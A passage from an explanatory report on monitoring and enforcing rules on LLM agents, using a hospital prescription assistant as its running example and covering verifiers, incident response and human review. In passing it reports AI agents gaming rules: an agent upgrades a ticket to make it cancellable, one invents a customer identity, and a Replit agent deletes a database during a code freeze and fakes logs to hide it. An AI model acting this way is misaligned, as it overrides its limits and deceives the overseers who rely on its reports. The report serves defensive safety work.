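3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak or a late notice.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to address, and write a requirement for each.
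6. Rewrite each requirement as a rule that software can check.

The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule that no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient. The requirement for prompt news becomes an ordering rule that the assistant must email every attendee after each change to an event. Software then blocks, requires, or automatically allows each proposed action, or asks the user to confirm it.

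The privacy rule works only if private data are correctly labeled. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that every tool carry labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data are, and how far to trust its output.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every possible trace of a model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found traces that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The assistant could still reschedule an event and notify everyone under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and do not block all useful work, but it comes from a simplified model. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

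Language models now also help with hazard analysis, which creates a new risk because a hazard the model misses never becomes a rule. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool built on a language model, treating the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a point in the tool's code.

### Checking each action as the agent proposes it

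Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules with three parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. The allergy rule might look like this:

```
rule @allergy_check
trigger renew_prescription
check !has_clear_allergy_check
enforce stop
end
```

When the assistant proposes a renewal, AgentSpec runs the condition, a short Python function that searches the trace for a clear check. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so AgentSpec stops the task if there is no clear check. A rule can also have AgentSpec ask a person, run a preset action such as the missing check, or have the model reconsider. The last response is the weakest because the model chooses what to do instead.

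Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without rules in three settings. In the first, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and they report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. But the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless.

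In the second setting, a simulated household robot without the rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third setting, a simulated self-driving car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. The car's software, Apollo, contains no language model, so this result is only weak evidence about LLM-powered systems. The rules added only milliseconds of delay.

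The researchers wrote these rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks. The perfect scores therefore show that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards, but not how many hazards a hospital would fail to anticipate.

### Estimating the chance of a later violation

A rule that acts only at the last moment can be too late. Once a car cannot brake in time, a rule against collisions is useless. ProbGuard tries to intervene earlier by estimating the probability that a task will stay safe. It works in five steps:

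1. Run the agent many times and record the traces.
2. Reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and convert the counts into probabilities.
4. During a new task, calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
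5. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Step 3 produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the agent moved from state i to state j in nᵢⱼ of the nᵢ recorded steps out of i, and kᵢ next states are possible, the estimated probability of moving to j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

The added 1 prevents a possible move that never occurred in the recordings from getting a probability of zero.

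Suppose the hospital assistant has chosen a drug but not checked for allergies. Its next event is a clear check 80% of the time, a premature renewal 5% of the time, and something that leaves the state unchanged 15% of the time. The chance that it eventually renews too early is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. With θ at 0.95, ProbGuard would intervene, because the 94% chance of staying safe is too low. (These numbers are invented.)

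The household test of ProbGuard used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded traces for each task. With θ at 0.9 and warnings in the prompt, the share of unsafe outcomes fell from 40.63% to 14.07%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, prominently cites this result as a 65.37% reduction. That reduction is relative, and about one outcome in seven was still unsafe. Task completion fell from 59.38% to 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original rate, but the review gives 80.4% as the completion rate itself.

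Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, measuring how early it warned of violations in seven scenarios and how often it flagged safe drives. Their results at three thresholds are below.

| Threshold θ | Safe drives flagged | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 9.3 seconds | 23.0 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 15.8 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

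The monitor is useless at the threshold that gave the 38.7-second warning, because it also flags every safe drive there. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. REDriver, an earlier system, usually gave even less notice at its own published settings.

The delay is small. A full calculation took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household test, but calculating the probabilities in advance reduced this to under 50 milliseconds. In the driving test, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

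ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee on the accuracy of its estimates, but the tested versions did not meet its conditions. The household models needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the tests used 30. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the assistant behaves differently after a long conversation and no fact records its length, the estimates will be wrong however many traces the hospital collects.

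### Applying the rule before the action exists

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which applies rules while the model is still writing its next tool call. Agent-C translates each rule into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. If the unfinished call cannot satisfy the rules given the trace so far, Agent-C backtracks and has the model write something else. For example, a model that began a renewal before the allergy check might then write the check instead.

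Agents built on leading commercial models followed the rules in 80.56% of cases without guardrails and in 100% with Agent-C. In another comparison, the rates were 82.27% with AgentSpec, 73.8% with the DynaGuard guardrail and 100% with Agent-C. Dantas and colleagues report that the commercial models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the settings were retail and airline service. They found no figure for the delay, which matters because the solver runs repeatedly. A hospital that rents its model usually can't intervene while the model is writing, so for hosted models Agent-C presumably checks each call after it is complete.

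Before the system goes live, Google's VeriGuard has a language model write a policy as a small program, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets a formal specification. The proven program then checks the agent's actions at runtime. For the hospital, the policy could take a proposed renewal and the trace as inputs and return "allow" or "refuse". The proof would show that it returns "refuse" for every possible trace without a clear check, including traces nobody has tested. According to Dantas and colleagues, this approach requires a finite policy fixed in advance. Their comparison of runtime delays does not include VeriGuard.

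Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, verifies the agent's plan for each request and also checks every action:

1. Before deployment, a language model drafts formal rules from the written policies, and people check and correct them.
2. For each request, the model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and branches that depend on earlier results. It can reuse plans for standard procedures that have already passed verification.
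3. A program verifier called Dafny examines every path through the flowchart. It checks that each tool gets valid inputs, that no path gets stuck, and that no path breaks a rule.
4. If the plan fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
5. During the task, a monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks it if the longer trace would break a rule. The agent then consults the plan for another way forward.

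Suppose the hospital assistant plans to read the medication list, look at the age of the last kidney test and then renew the drug. Dafny would reject this plan before any tool ran, because it could renew the drug without an allergy check. If the plan included the check but the model skipped it, the monitor would block the renewal.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail, and 43 longer jobs involving files and documents. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared Soteria with no guardrails and with three alternatives: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec, and a rule checker called Agent Behavioral Contracts. With Soteria, none of the models broke any rules. No alternative kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations in any setting. On average, the models also completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation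 with Soteria as with the best alternative.

Soteria's lead in completed tasks is less certain for smaller models. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in compliance was clearer, with 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

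Most of the gain in compliance came from the runtime monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with unverified plans kept 74% of tasks free of violations. Verifying the plans raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. For Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised the share only from 54% to 56%. Proving that a plan follows the rules offers little protection if the model departs from the plan, so a hospital that could use only one of the two methods should choose the monitor.

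The monitor added negligible delay compared with the language model. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model, and the slowest 1% of turns took about 5 to 8 seconds or more. Cost is a bigger drawback. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without guardrails.

The perfect compliance scores of Agent-C and Soteria need careful reading because the tests count violations of the same rules that each system enforces. A score below 100% would suggest a fault in the software. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, so their 98 rules probably fit the test tasks better than a hospital's first set of rules would fit its patients.

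### Turning written policies into formal rules

Those corrections illustrate the translation problem: a formal rule can be well formed and still mean something other than the policy it came from. Suppose a language model translates "no renewal before an allergy check" as

G(renew → F clear)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so this formula requires a clear allergy check at some point after every renewal. It contains the right events and any monitor will accept it, but it reverses their order. An assistant that renewed the drug at 09:14:12 and checked for allergies at 09:14:20 would comply, while one that ran the check first and never repeated it would break the rule.

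*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how often this kind of error occurs in a related task, in which models translated plain descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, a formal language that planning programs use. The puzzles involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A program compared each translation with a correct version, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on such puzzles, did best with 34.2%.

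Dantas and colleagues use these two figures as their main evidence that specification is the bottleneck for the whole field. The evidence is indirect because the puzzles are not safety rules. The models also date from 2024, so current models may do much better. Zuo and colleagues also found that many errors came from models labelling objects with types that the supplied version of the puzzle did not use. Accuracy rose considerably when they ignored those labels, so some of the failures were errors of format rather than meaning. The more useful lesson is the gap between writing a problem that a planner can solve and writing the right problem, because a hospital that tested only whether its rules ran would miss most such errors.

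AgentSpec provides evidence closer to the hospital's task. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the household robot, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. For the self-driving car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight.

A hospital can test a translation without reading the logic. A pharmacist could label a few dozen short traces as acceptable or not, including some where the check is for the wrong patient or comes after the renewal, and a programmer could run the traces through the monitor. The reversed formula above would fail on the first trace with the events in the wrong order. Some translation tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous wording, though Dantas and colleagues report that errors remain for unfamiliar requirements.

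The review by Dantas and colleagues covers work from 2022 to 2026, with a main search in May 2026, so it does not include Soteria. It calls runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but finds that the guarantees of such monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences. It rates the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. None received "High", and seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

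The translation figures of 24.8% to 34.2% are rated Very Low, as are the 100% compliance results of Agent-C and AgentSpec, which share one rating. The 65.37% reduction has no rating of its own, but ProbGuard's early warnings are rated Very Low. The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that over 90% of translations into temporal logic are well formed. The second figure measures only whether the translations are grammatical, not whether the rules are right.

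These ratings may even be generous, because Dantas and colleagues started each claim at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". When three of the review's authors repeated the search in September, they also agreed on 11 eligible studies that the review had left out, ten of which predated the original search.

### Missing events and wrong rules

A monitor can check only what the client records as an event. The assistant might write "you can safely keep taking your tablets" in its draft reply, which could do as much harm as a renewal, but the allergy rule does not apply because the assistant has not called the renewal tool. When He and colleagues checked the coverage of their rules, they likewise considered only policies that software can enforce on tool calls.

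An event can also be misleading. Suppose the allergy tool returns "clear" whenever a patient's allergy list is empty, even if her allergy appears only in a scanned letter. The monitor moves to "Checked" and allows the renewal. A proof in advance doesn't help, because it assumes that each tool behaves as described. Soteria stops a task if a tool's result contradicts its description, but "clear" is a valid result. The hospital would need the tool to distinguish "no known allergies", confirmed by a clinician, from "nothing recorded".

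A rule may be wrong even when its translation is exact. The improved allergy rule requires only that an earlier check was clear. If a second check finds an allergy a minute later, the monitor still allows the renewal because the first check was clear. The software would report full compliance, and a safety officer who saw only that result would have no reason to look further. Requiring the most recent check to be clear would fix this case.

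Agents can also satisfy a rule in ways its writers did not intend. In one of the airline tests without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two reservations. It upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. Soteria's formula for eligibility accepts a reservation if an earlier lookup showed business class. That formula alone would allow an agent to upgrade a ticket, look it up again and cancel it. A hospital assistant with permission to edit records could similarly mark an allergy as resolved and repeat the check. Withholding the editing tool would prevent this.

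## What happens after an alarm

When the client refuses to renew lisinopril because the allergy check is missing, it guards against an allergic reaction, but the patient is still running out of blood-pressure tablets and may come to harm if nobody follows up. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what the software does after each kind of alarm.

### Six responses and when each is safe

The table sets out the main options. A fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour to which the system switches when a check fails.

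| Response | Hospital example | Safe when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuse the renewal | The patient can wait until someone follows up | She goes without treatment |
| Revise | Give the model the reason and ask for a new proposal | The same checks run on every new proposal | The model finds a version that passes but is still wrong |
| Fallback | Send a fixed reply and use the ordinary renewal queue | The simpler behaviour suits every case that might reach it | An emergency gets a standard reply |
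| Hand over | Send the case to a pharmacist | Someone qualified can act in time | The pharmacist is overloaded or approves without reading |
| Undo | Withdraw the renewal from the queue | Nobody has acted on it yet | Some effects remain |
| Shut down | Switch off the renewal tool | Staff can do the work by hand | Every patient's request waits |

Blocks in ordinary prescribing software have already harmed patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing after computers started warning clinicians about risky orders. But one alert, which made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, delayed urgent treatment for four patients. In another study, surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced that was meant to shorten preventive antibiotic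 courses in heart surgery.

One remedy is to let users override the block, but only with some effort. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system where physicians had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They overrode only 3% of the alerts this way. A repeat blood test can usually wait for a phone call, but an urgent drug may not be able to. For a renewal, the client could work out how many tablets the patient has left. If she has ten days' supply, the case can join the pharmacist's normal queue, but if she has only one, someone should review it that day.

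A fallback needs its own safety check. For example, a fixed reply promising an answer within two days would be reasonable for a patient with a dry cough but dangerous for one who reports swollen lips, which can signal a rare, life-threatening reaction to lisinopril.

The hospital also has to decide what the system does if the monitor crashes. Ng and colleagues recommend denying by default and referring unknown actions to a person. This suits renewals, but not a system that passes urgent test results to physicians, where withholding a result may be riskier than delivering it unchecked. That system should probably deliver the result with a warning that the check did not run.

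Undoing an action works only while the hospital still controls its effects. The client can withdraw an unsigned renewal, but once the pharmacy has dispensed the tablets, someone has to phone the patient. Shutting down can leave tasks half finished. For example, if the assistant tells a patient that her tablets are on the way and the hospital switches off the renewal tool before the order goes out, she will wait for tablets that nobody has ordered. Staff therefore need a list of open tasks, which they can compile from the traces. If the fault is in one tool, switching off only that tool leaves fewer tasks to finish by hand.

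### Sending the action back to the model

Asking the model to revise is attractive because it needs no staff and may still get the task done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and three designs. Each combination of model and design attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each, for 2,970 episodes in total.

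In the baseline design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In a design called Triad, the same model played three roles: a planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the tool call or reply, and a verifier approved or rejected it. After a rejection, the actor received the reason and tried again. A variant called Triad-Safety added the company's safety rules to the verifier's prompt.

An episode was successful if the company's database ended in the correct state. It was a safe success if the agent also verified the customer's identity before changing anything, got explicit consent for irreversible transactions, and never made up details such as a customer number. Each cell in the table gives the share of all tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

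| Model and tasks | Baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety | Token use, Triad-Safety against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 2.0 times |

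The safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations. It was no higher than 2.6% without the verifiers, so they did not cause the low rates. They changed the overall success rate by less than four percentage points. The clearest benefit was for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, where safe successes rose from 1 in 150 episodes to 7 or 8. Token use, a measure of how much text the model reads and writes, rose 2.0 to 2.8 times with a verifier.

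For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposed tool calls that broke a rule, yet almost every successful episode was still unsafe. Sah and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise a violation but often cannot find a compliant alternative. Another possible reason is that the verifier had instructions to approve any tool that searches for data, while the main violation in these episodes was the use of invented identifiers.

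One baseline episode shows how the two could combine. A customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup gave the agent access to an account without verifying the customer's identity. A verifier following its instructions would have approved that search. Once the agent has made such a call, the episode cannot count as a safe success, whatever the verifier blocks later. Sah and colleagues propose having ordinary code reject any identifier that does not appear earlier in the trace.

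The models' recovery after a block was also poor, but they often failed even without one. Reported recovery rates ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero in retail, where that model's figure is based on only three safety rejections. Across the two designs with verifiers, the success rate was 21.3% in episodes without errors, 18.7% in those with only rejections, 13.1% in those with only tool errors, and 7.7% in those with both. Rejections alone therefore seem to have lowered the success rate only slightly, although the groups of episodes may have differed in difficulty.

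The study did not test strict blocking, because after three rejections in a row the software accepted the actor's last proposal by default so that the episode could continue. This happened in 28 episodes, and counting them as failures changed the outcome of only one. But rescoring episodes cannot show what an agent would have done if the software had kept blocking it. It might have asked the customer for more information, handed the case over or got stuck. A hospital should not copy this default, because a renewal that the verifier had rejected three times would go through.

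More attempts would probably not have helped. Over 95% of rejection streaks ended after one rejection, and in the 28 stuck episodes the verifier gave the same reason each time. A hospital could reasonably allow one revision and then hand the case to a person.

In one airline episode, a customer claimed to have booked a ticket ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, but the airline's record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The verifier blocked the refund and the agent explained the policy. When the customer insisted, the agent sent a person the case with a short summary. The benchmark correctly counted this as a success.

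The low success rates are weak evidence about larger models. GPT-5.4-mini with Soteria's controls completed about half of a similar set of airline tasks without a violation. Whatever the model, an interception rate does not measure how many tasks the system completes safely.

### Accepting a task as done only on evidence

An assistant might report that it has renewed a drug even though the client blocked the renewal, and the physician would then have no reason to follow up. Ng and colleagues propose evidence-gated completion, in which the software counts a task as done only when an outside check confirms it.

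The builder writes a short list of requirements for each type of task, and the trace must contain hard evidence that each requirement was met. The prescription renewal might require a physician's signature on the exact version sent and an acknowledgement from the pharmacy showing the same drug and dose. If either is missing, the task stays open and visible to staff. For a software repair, Ng and colleagues require the changed file, a run of the developer's tests, the test results, and a saved version that links the change to those results.

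An audit of 32 public cases, one of them disputed, examined how a model or agent's faulty work came to be presented as correct or complete. It identified the minimum evidence that would have exposed each case: a citation check in 8 cases, captured logs in 8, a test run in 7, human approval in 5, the state of an outside system in 3, and a screenshot in 1. The audit included only cases of false completion, so it suggests which checks are useful but not how often agents make such claims.

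Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues reviewed, only two had a documented full gate: GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld. Copilot's gate depends largely on tests that the customer's developers write.

The evidence gate checks the result after the agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the damage. In one case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An evidence gate could have rejected the agent's report, but only a permission check before the deletion could have saved the database.

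The outside check can also be incomplete. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of software patches that looked correct on a benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. Similarly, a prescription renewal can have a valid signature and a pharmacy acknowledgement and still be the wrong treatment for a patient with a cough.

### Repairing an incident and preventing the next one

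Some harmful actions will get past every earlier check. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that responds to them while the agent is still running. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, works in four stages:

1. **Detect.** After the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the rules for that tool. Each rule describes an incident in plain language, and the agent inspects its surroundings to see whether one has occurred.
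2. **Contain.** The agent follows the rule's instructions to stop the harm.
3. **Recover.** It restores a safe state and ends the original task.
4. **Eradicate.** It writes a new rule that will block similar plans before they run.

In one example, a simulated household robot pours coffee on a television that is on. The robot then turns off the television, wipes up the coffee and writes a rule against pouring liquid on electrical appliances. A similar system in a hospital might discover that a prescription renewal had reached the queue without an allergy check, withdraw it, confirm that the pharmacy had not received it, and block similar plans in future.

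Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5. They wrote the incident rules by hand from the benchmarks' risk descriptions and judged the outcomes themselves. The table shows their results summed across risk categories.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable incidents | 535 |
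| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The perfect repair score for programming excludes 445 incidents, or 78%, in categories that Xiao and colleagues considered irreversible, such as deleting a sensitive file or posting one online. AIR can only try to prevent a repeat of such actions, so the hospital still needs a check before they run.

The new rules reduced repeat incidents in a separate test, in which the agents attempted the same sample of tasks in three rounds and kept the rules they had written. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 programming tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. Because the tasks did not change between rounds, this is good evidence that an agent can avoid repeating an incident, but weaker evidence that its rules will cover new ones.

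AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. This is encouraging, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. The test counted tasks that AIR mistakenly flagged as incidents, but not safe plans that the newly written rules might block. If an agent responded to one allergy incident by writing a rule against all blood-pressure renewals, many patients could face delays. A pharmacist should review each new rule before it takes effect.

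AIR also relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognise and repair it. Without written repair instructions, the success rate for repairs fell from 92% to 81% for the household robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. When GPT-5 wrote the incident rules, some called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues suggest referring cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence.

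Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds on average and repair took 11 to 26 seconds, which is fast enough to withdraw a renewal before most physicians would sign it. However, safe household and browser tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR.

### How often human review fails

Handing a case to a person is safe only if that person catches the error. Studies of AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health, give some idea of how often people do. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe on their own.

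*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version in 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o and could follow or ignore it. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of these cases, the final notes reflected some or all of that advice. The clinicians therefore stopped only 48 of the 115 (42%). Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

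The tool's advice also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes, reducing a risk in their first notes in 118 cases. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but the detailed results list 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. On these figures, the advice removed or reduced more risks than it added, although the study had no comparison group.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap may be exaggerated. When the researchers rechecked the 37 harmful cases rated as major, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant making a change. The ratings were also subjective, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37.

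The results fit the simpler explanation that busy people tend to leave things as they are. In 362 cases, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful advice. This tendency could be more dangerous in the hospital example, where the assistant writes the first draft, because a physician who changes nothing approves any errors in it.

Penda then turned the tool into an alarm. The second version runs in the background and returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one, and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can keep their original decision. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who said she would have missed signs of an infant's heart defect if the tool had not prompted her. A specialist confirmed the defect.

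*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which group they were rating found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alerts made little difference at first. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including in a comparison group where the tool ran in the background and clinicians did not see its alerts. The share was initially 35% to 40% in both groups, even though clinicians who saw the alerts had to acknowledge every red one. It fell to 20% in their group after Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, but stayed at about 40% in the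 comparison group. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so their separate effects can't be determined from the study.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves to the next. An alarm on a hospital draft should likewise appear before the physician discusses the renewal with the patient.

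The physicians found treatment errors in about 34% of visits whose final treatment result was green, compared with 68% of those where it was red. They often disagreed about what counted as an error (κ = 0.22 for treatment), so neither percentage is precise. Even so, a clinician who stopped checking whenever the result was green would probably miss many errors.

A later randomised trial tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically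 significant. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. It found no serious harm caused by the tool but was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Expert reviewers rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers considered 716 of these responses clinically unjustified. At least 484 of the unjustified responses followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 responses ignored it. A hospital that recorded only whether a physician had acknowledged or acted on an alarm would miss most of these failures, so it would also have to check whether the final decision dealt with the problem.

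## Watching for change over weeks and months

Checks on single requests cannot reveal a gradual decline. Suppose the share of the hospital assistant's drafts that leave out something the patient needed to know rises from 2% to 4% over the summer. Each faulty draft looks much like those from the spring, so a monitor that missed the earlier ones will miss these too. Only a count over many drafts shows that faulty drafts have become twice as common.

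### Where the changes come from

Drift is a change over time in inputs, data, model version or use that alters how the system performs. It can come from updates to the model or the documents, from a new clinic with different patients, or from physicians using the assistant for tasks nobody tested it on. DiMe, a digital medicine society, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from model drift, in which accuracy falls even though the inputs look the same.

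Hospitals have already dealt with drift in software that predicts conditions such as sepsis. Such software learns one task from one population's records, so engineers expect it to get worse as the patients change. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this expectation does not carry over to language models, which are not trained for one task in one population. The models' performance still varies with the prompt, the age of their knowledge and the setting, but less predictably. A hospital therefore learns little by comparing its patients with the training data, which it usually can't see, so it has to measure the model's drafts instead.

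### Fixed tests and trials of a new version

The simplest method is to rerun the same requests regularly. The hospital collects a few hundred past requests, has pharmacists agree on what a good draft must contain, and reruns the set every week and after every known change. The weekly run matters because a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model, as Kellogg and colleagues point out. Running the set once with a frozen copy of the prescribing guidance and once with the live copy helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the guidance.

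Reusing the same cases also makes small differences easier to see. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 500 cases and the new version fails 30. If each version were tested on a separate sample, chance alone would make the new one look at least this much worse about 7% of the time. On a shared set, the hospital can ignore the cases where the versions agree. If the new version fails 15 cases that the old one passed, and passes 5 that the old one failed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Because a model can answer the same request differently on different runs, the hospital should also run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

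A fixed set of test cases goes out of date as drugs, patients and uses change. Builders may also adjust their prompts until the system improves on those cases but not on others. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

A silent trial uses current requests instead. The new version receives a copy of each real request and writes a draft that no physician sees, while the old version handles the request as usual. Reviewers then compare the two drafts without knowing which version wrote each one. The client has to intercept any tool call by the new version that would change something, or the patient could get two renewals. The trial therefore cannot show how a task would have continued after a real action. It also cannot show whether physicians would have caught the new version's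 mistakes, since they never see its drafts.

A staged release can test how physicians respond to a new version, but it exposes some patients to that version. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels that runs its own assistant inside the patient record. Staff test each new model on medical exam questions and a set of internal tasks. Selected physicians then use it in real clinical work for a fixed period that depends on the size of the change. Whether everyone gets the new model depends on their feedback.

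### How small a change a sample can detect

Fixed tests miss whatever is new in live traffic, so experts also need to review a random sample of real drafts. Suppose the assistant writes 1,400 drafts a week, pharmacists review 200 of them, and 2% of drafts have historically been faulty. The pharmacists should expect to find about four faulty drafts a week, but the number will vary by chance.

A control chart plots each week's count against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. For a normal rate p and a sample of n drafts, the usual upper limit is

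np + 3√(np(1 − p))

Here the limit is 4 + 3 × 1.98, or 9.9, so ten or more faulty drafts in a week trigger an alarm. The table shows how well this limit works if the true rate changes and then stays at its new level.

| True share of faulty drafts | Chance of an alarm in any one week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.7% | 134 weeks |
| 3% | 8% | 12 weeks |
| 4% | 28% | 3.6 weeks |
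| 6% | 77% | 1.3 weeks |

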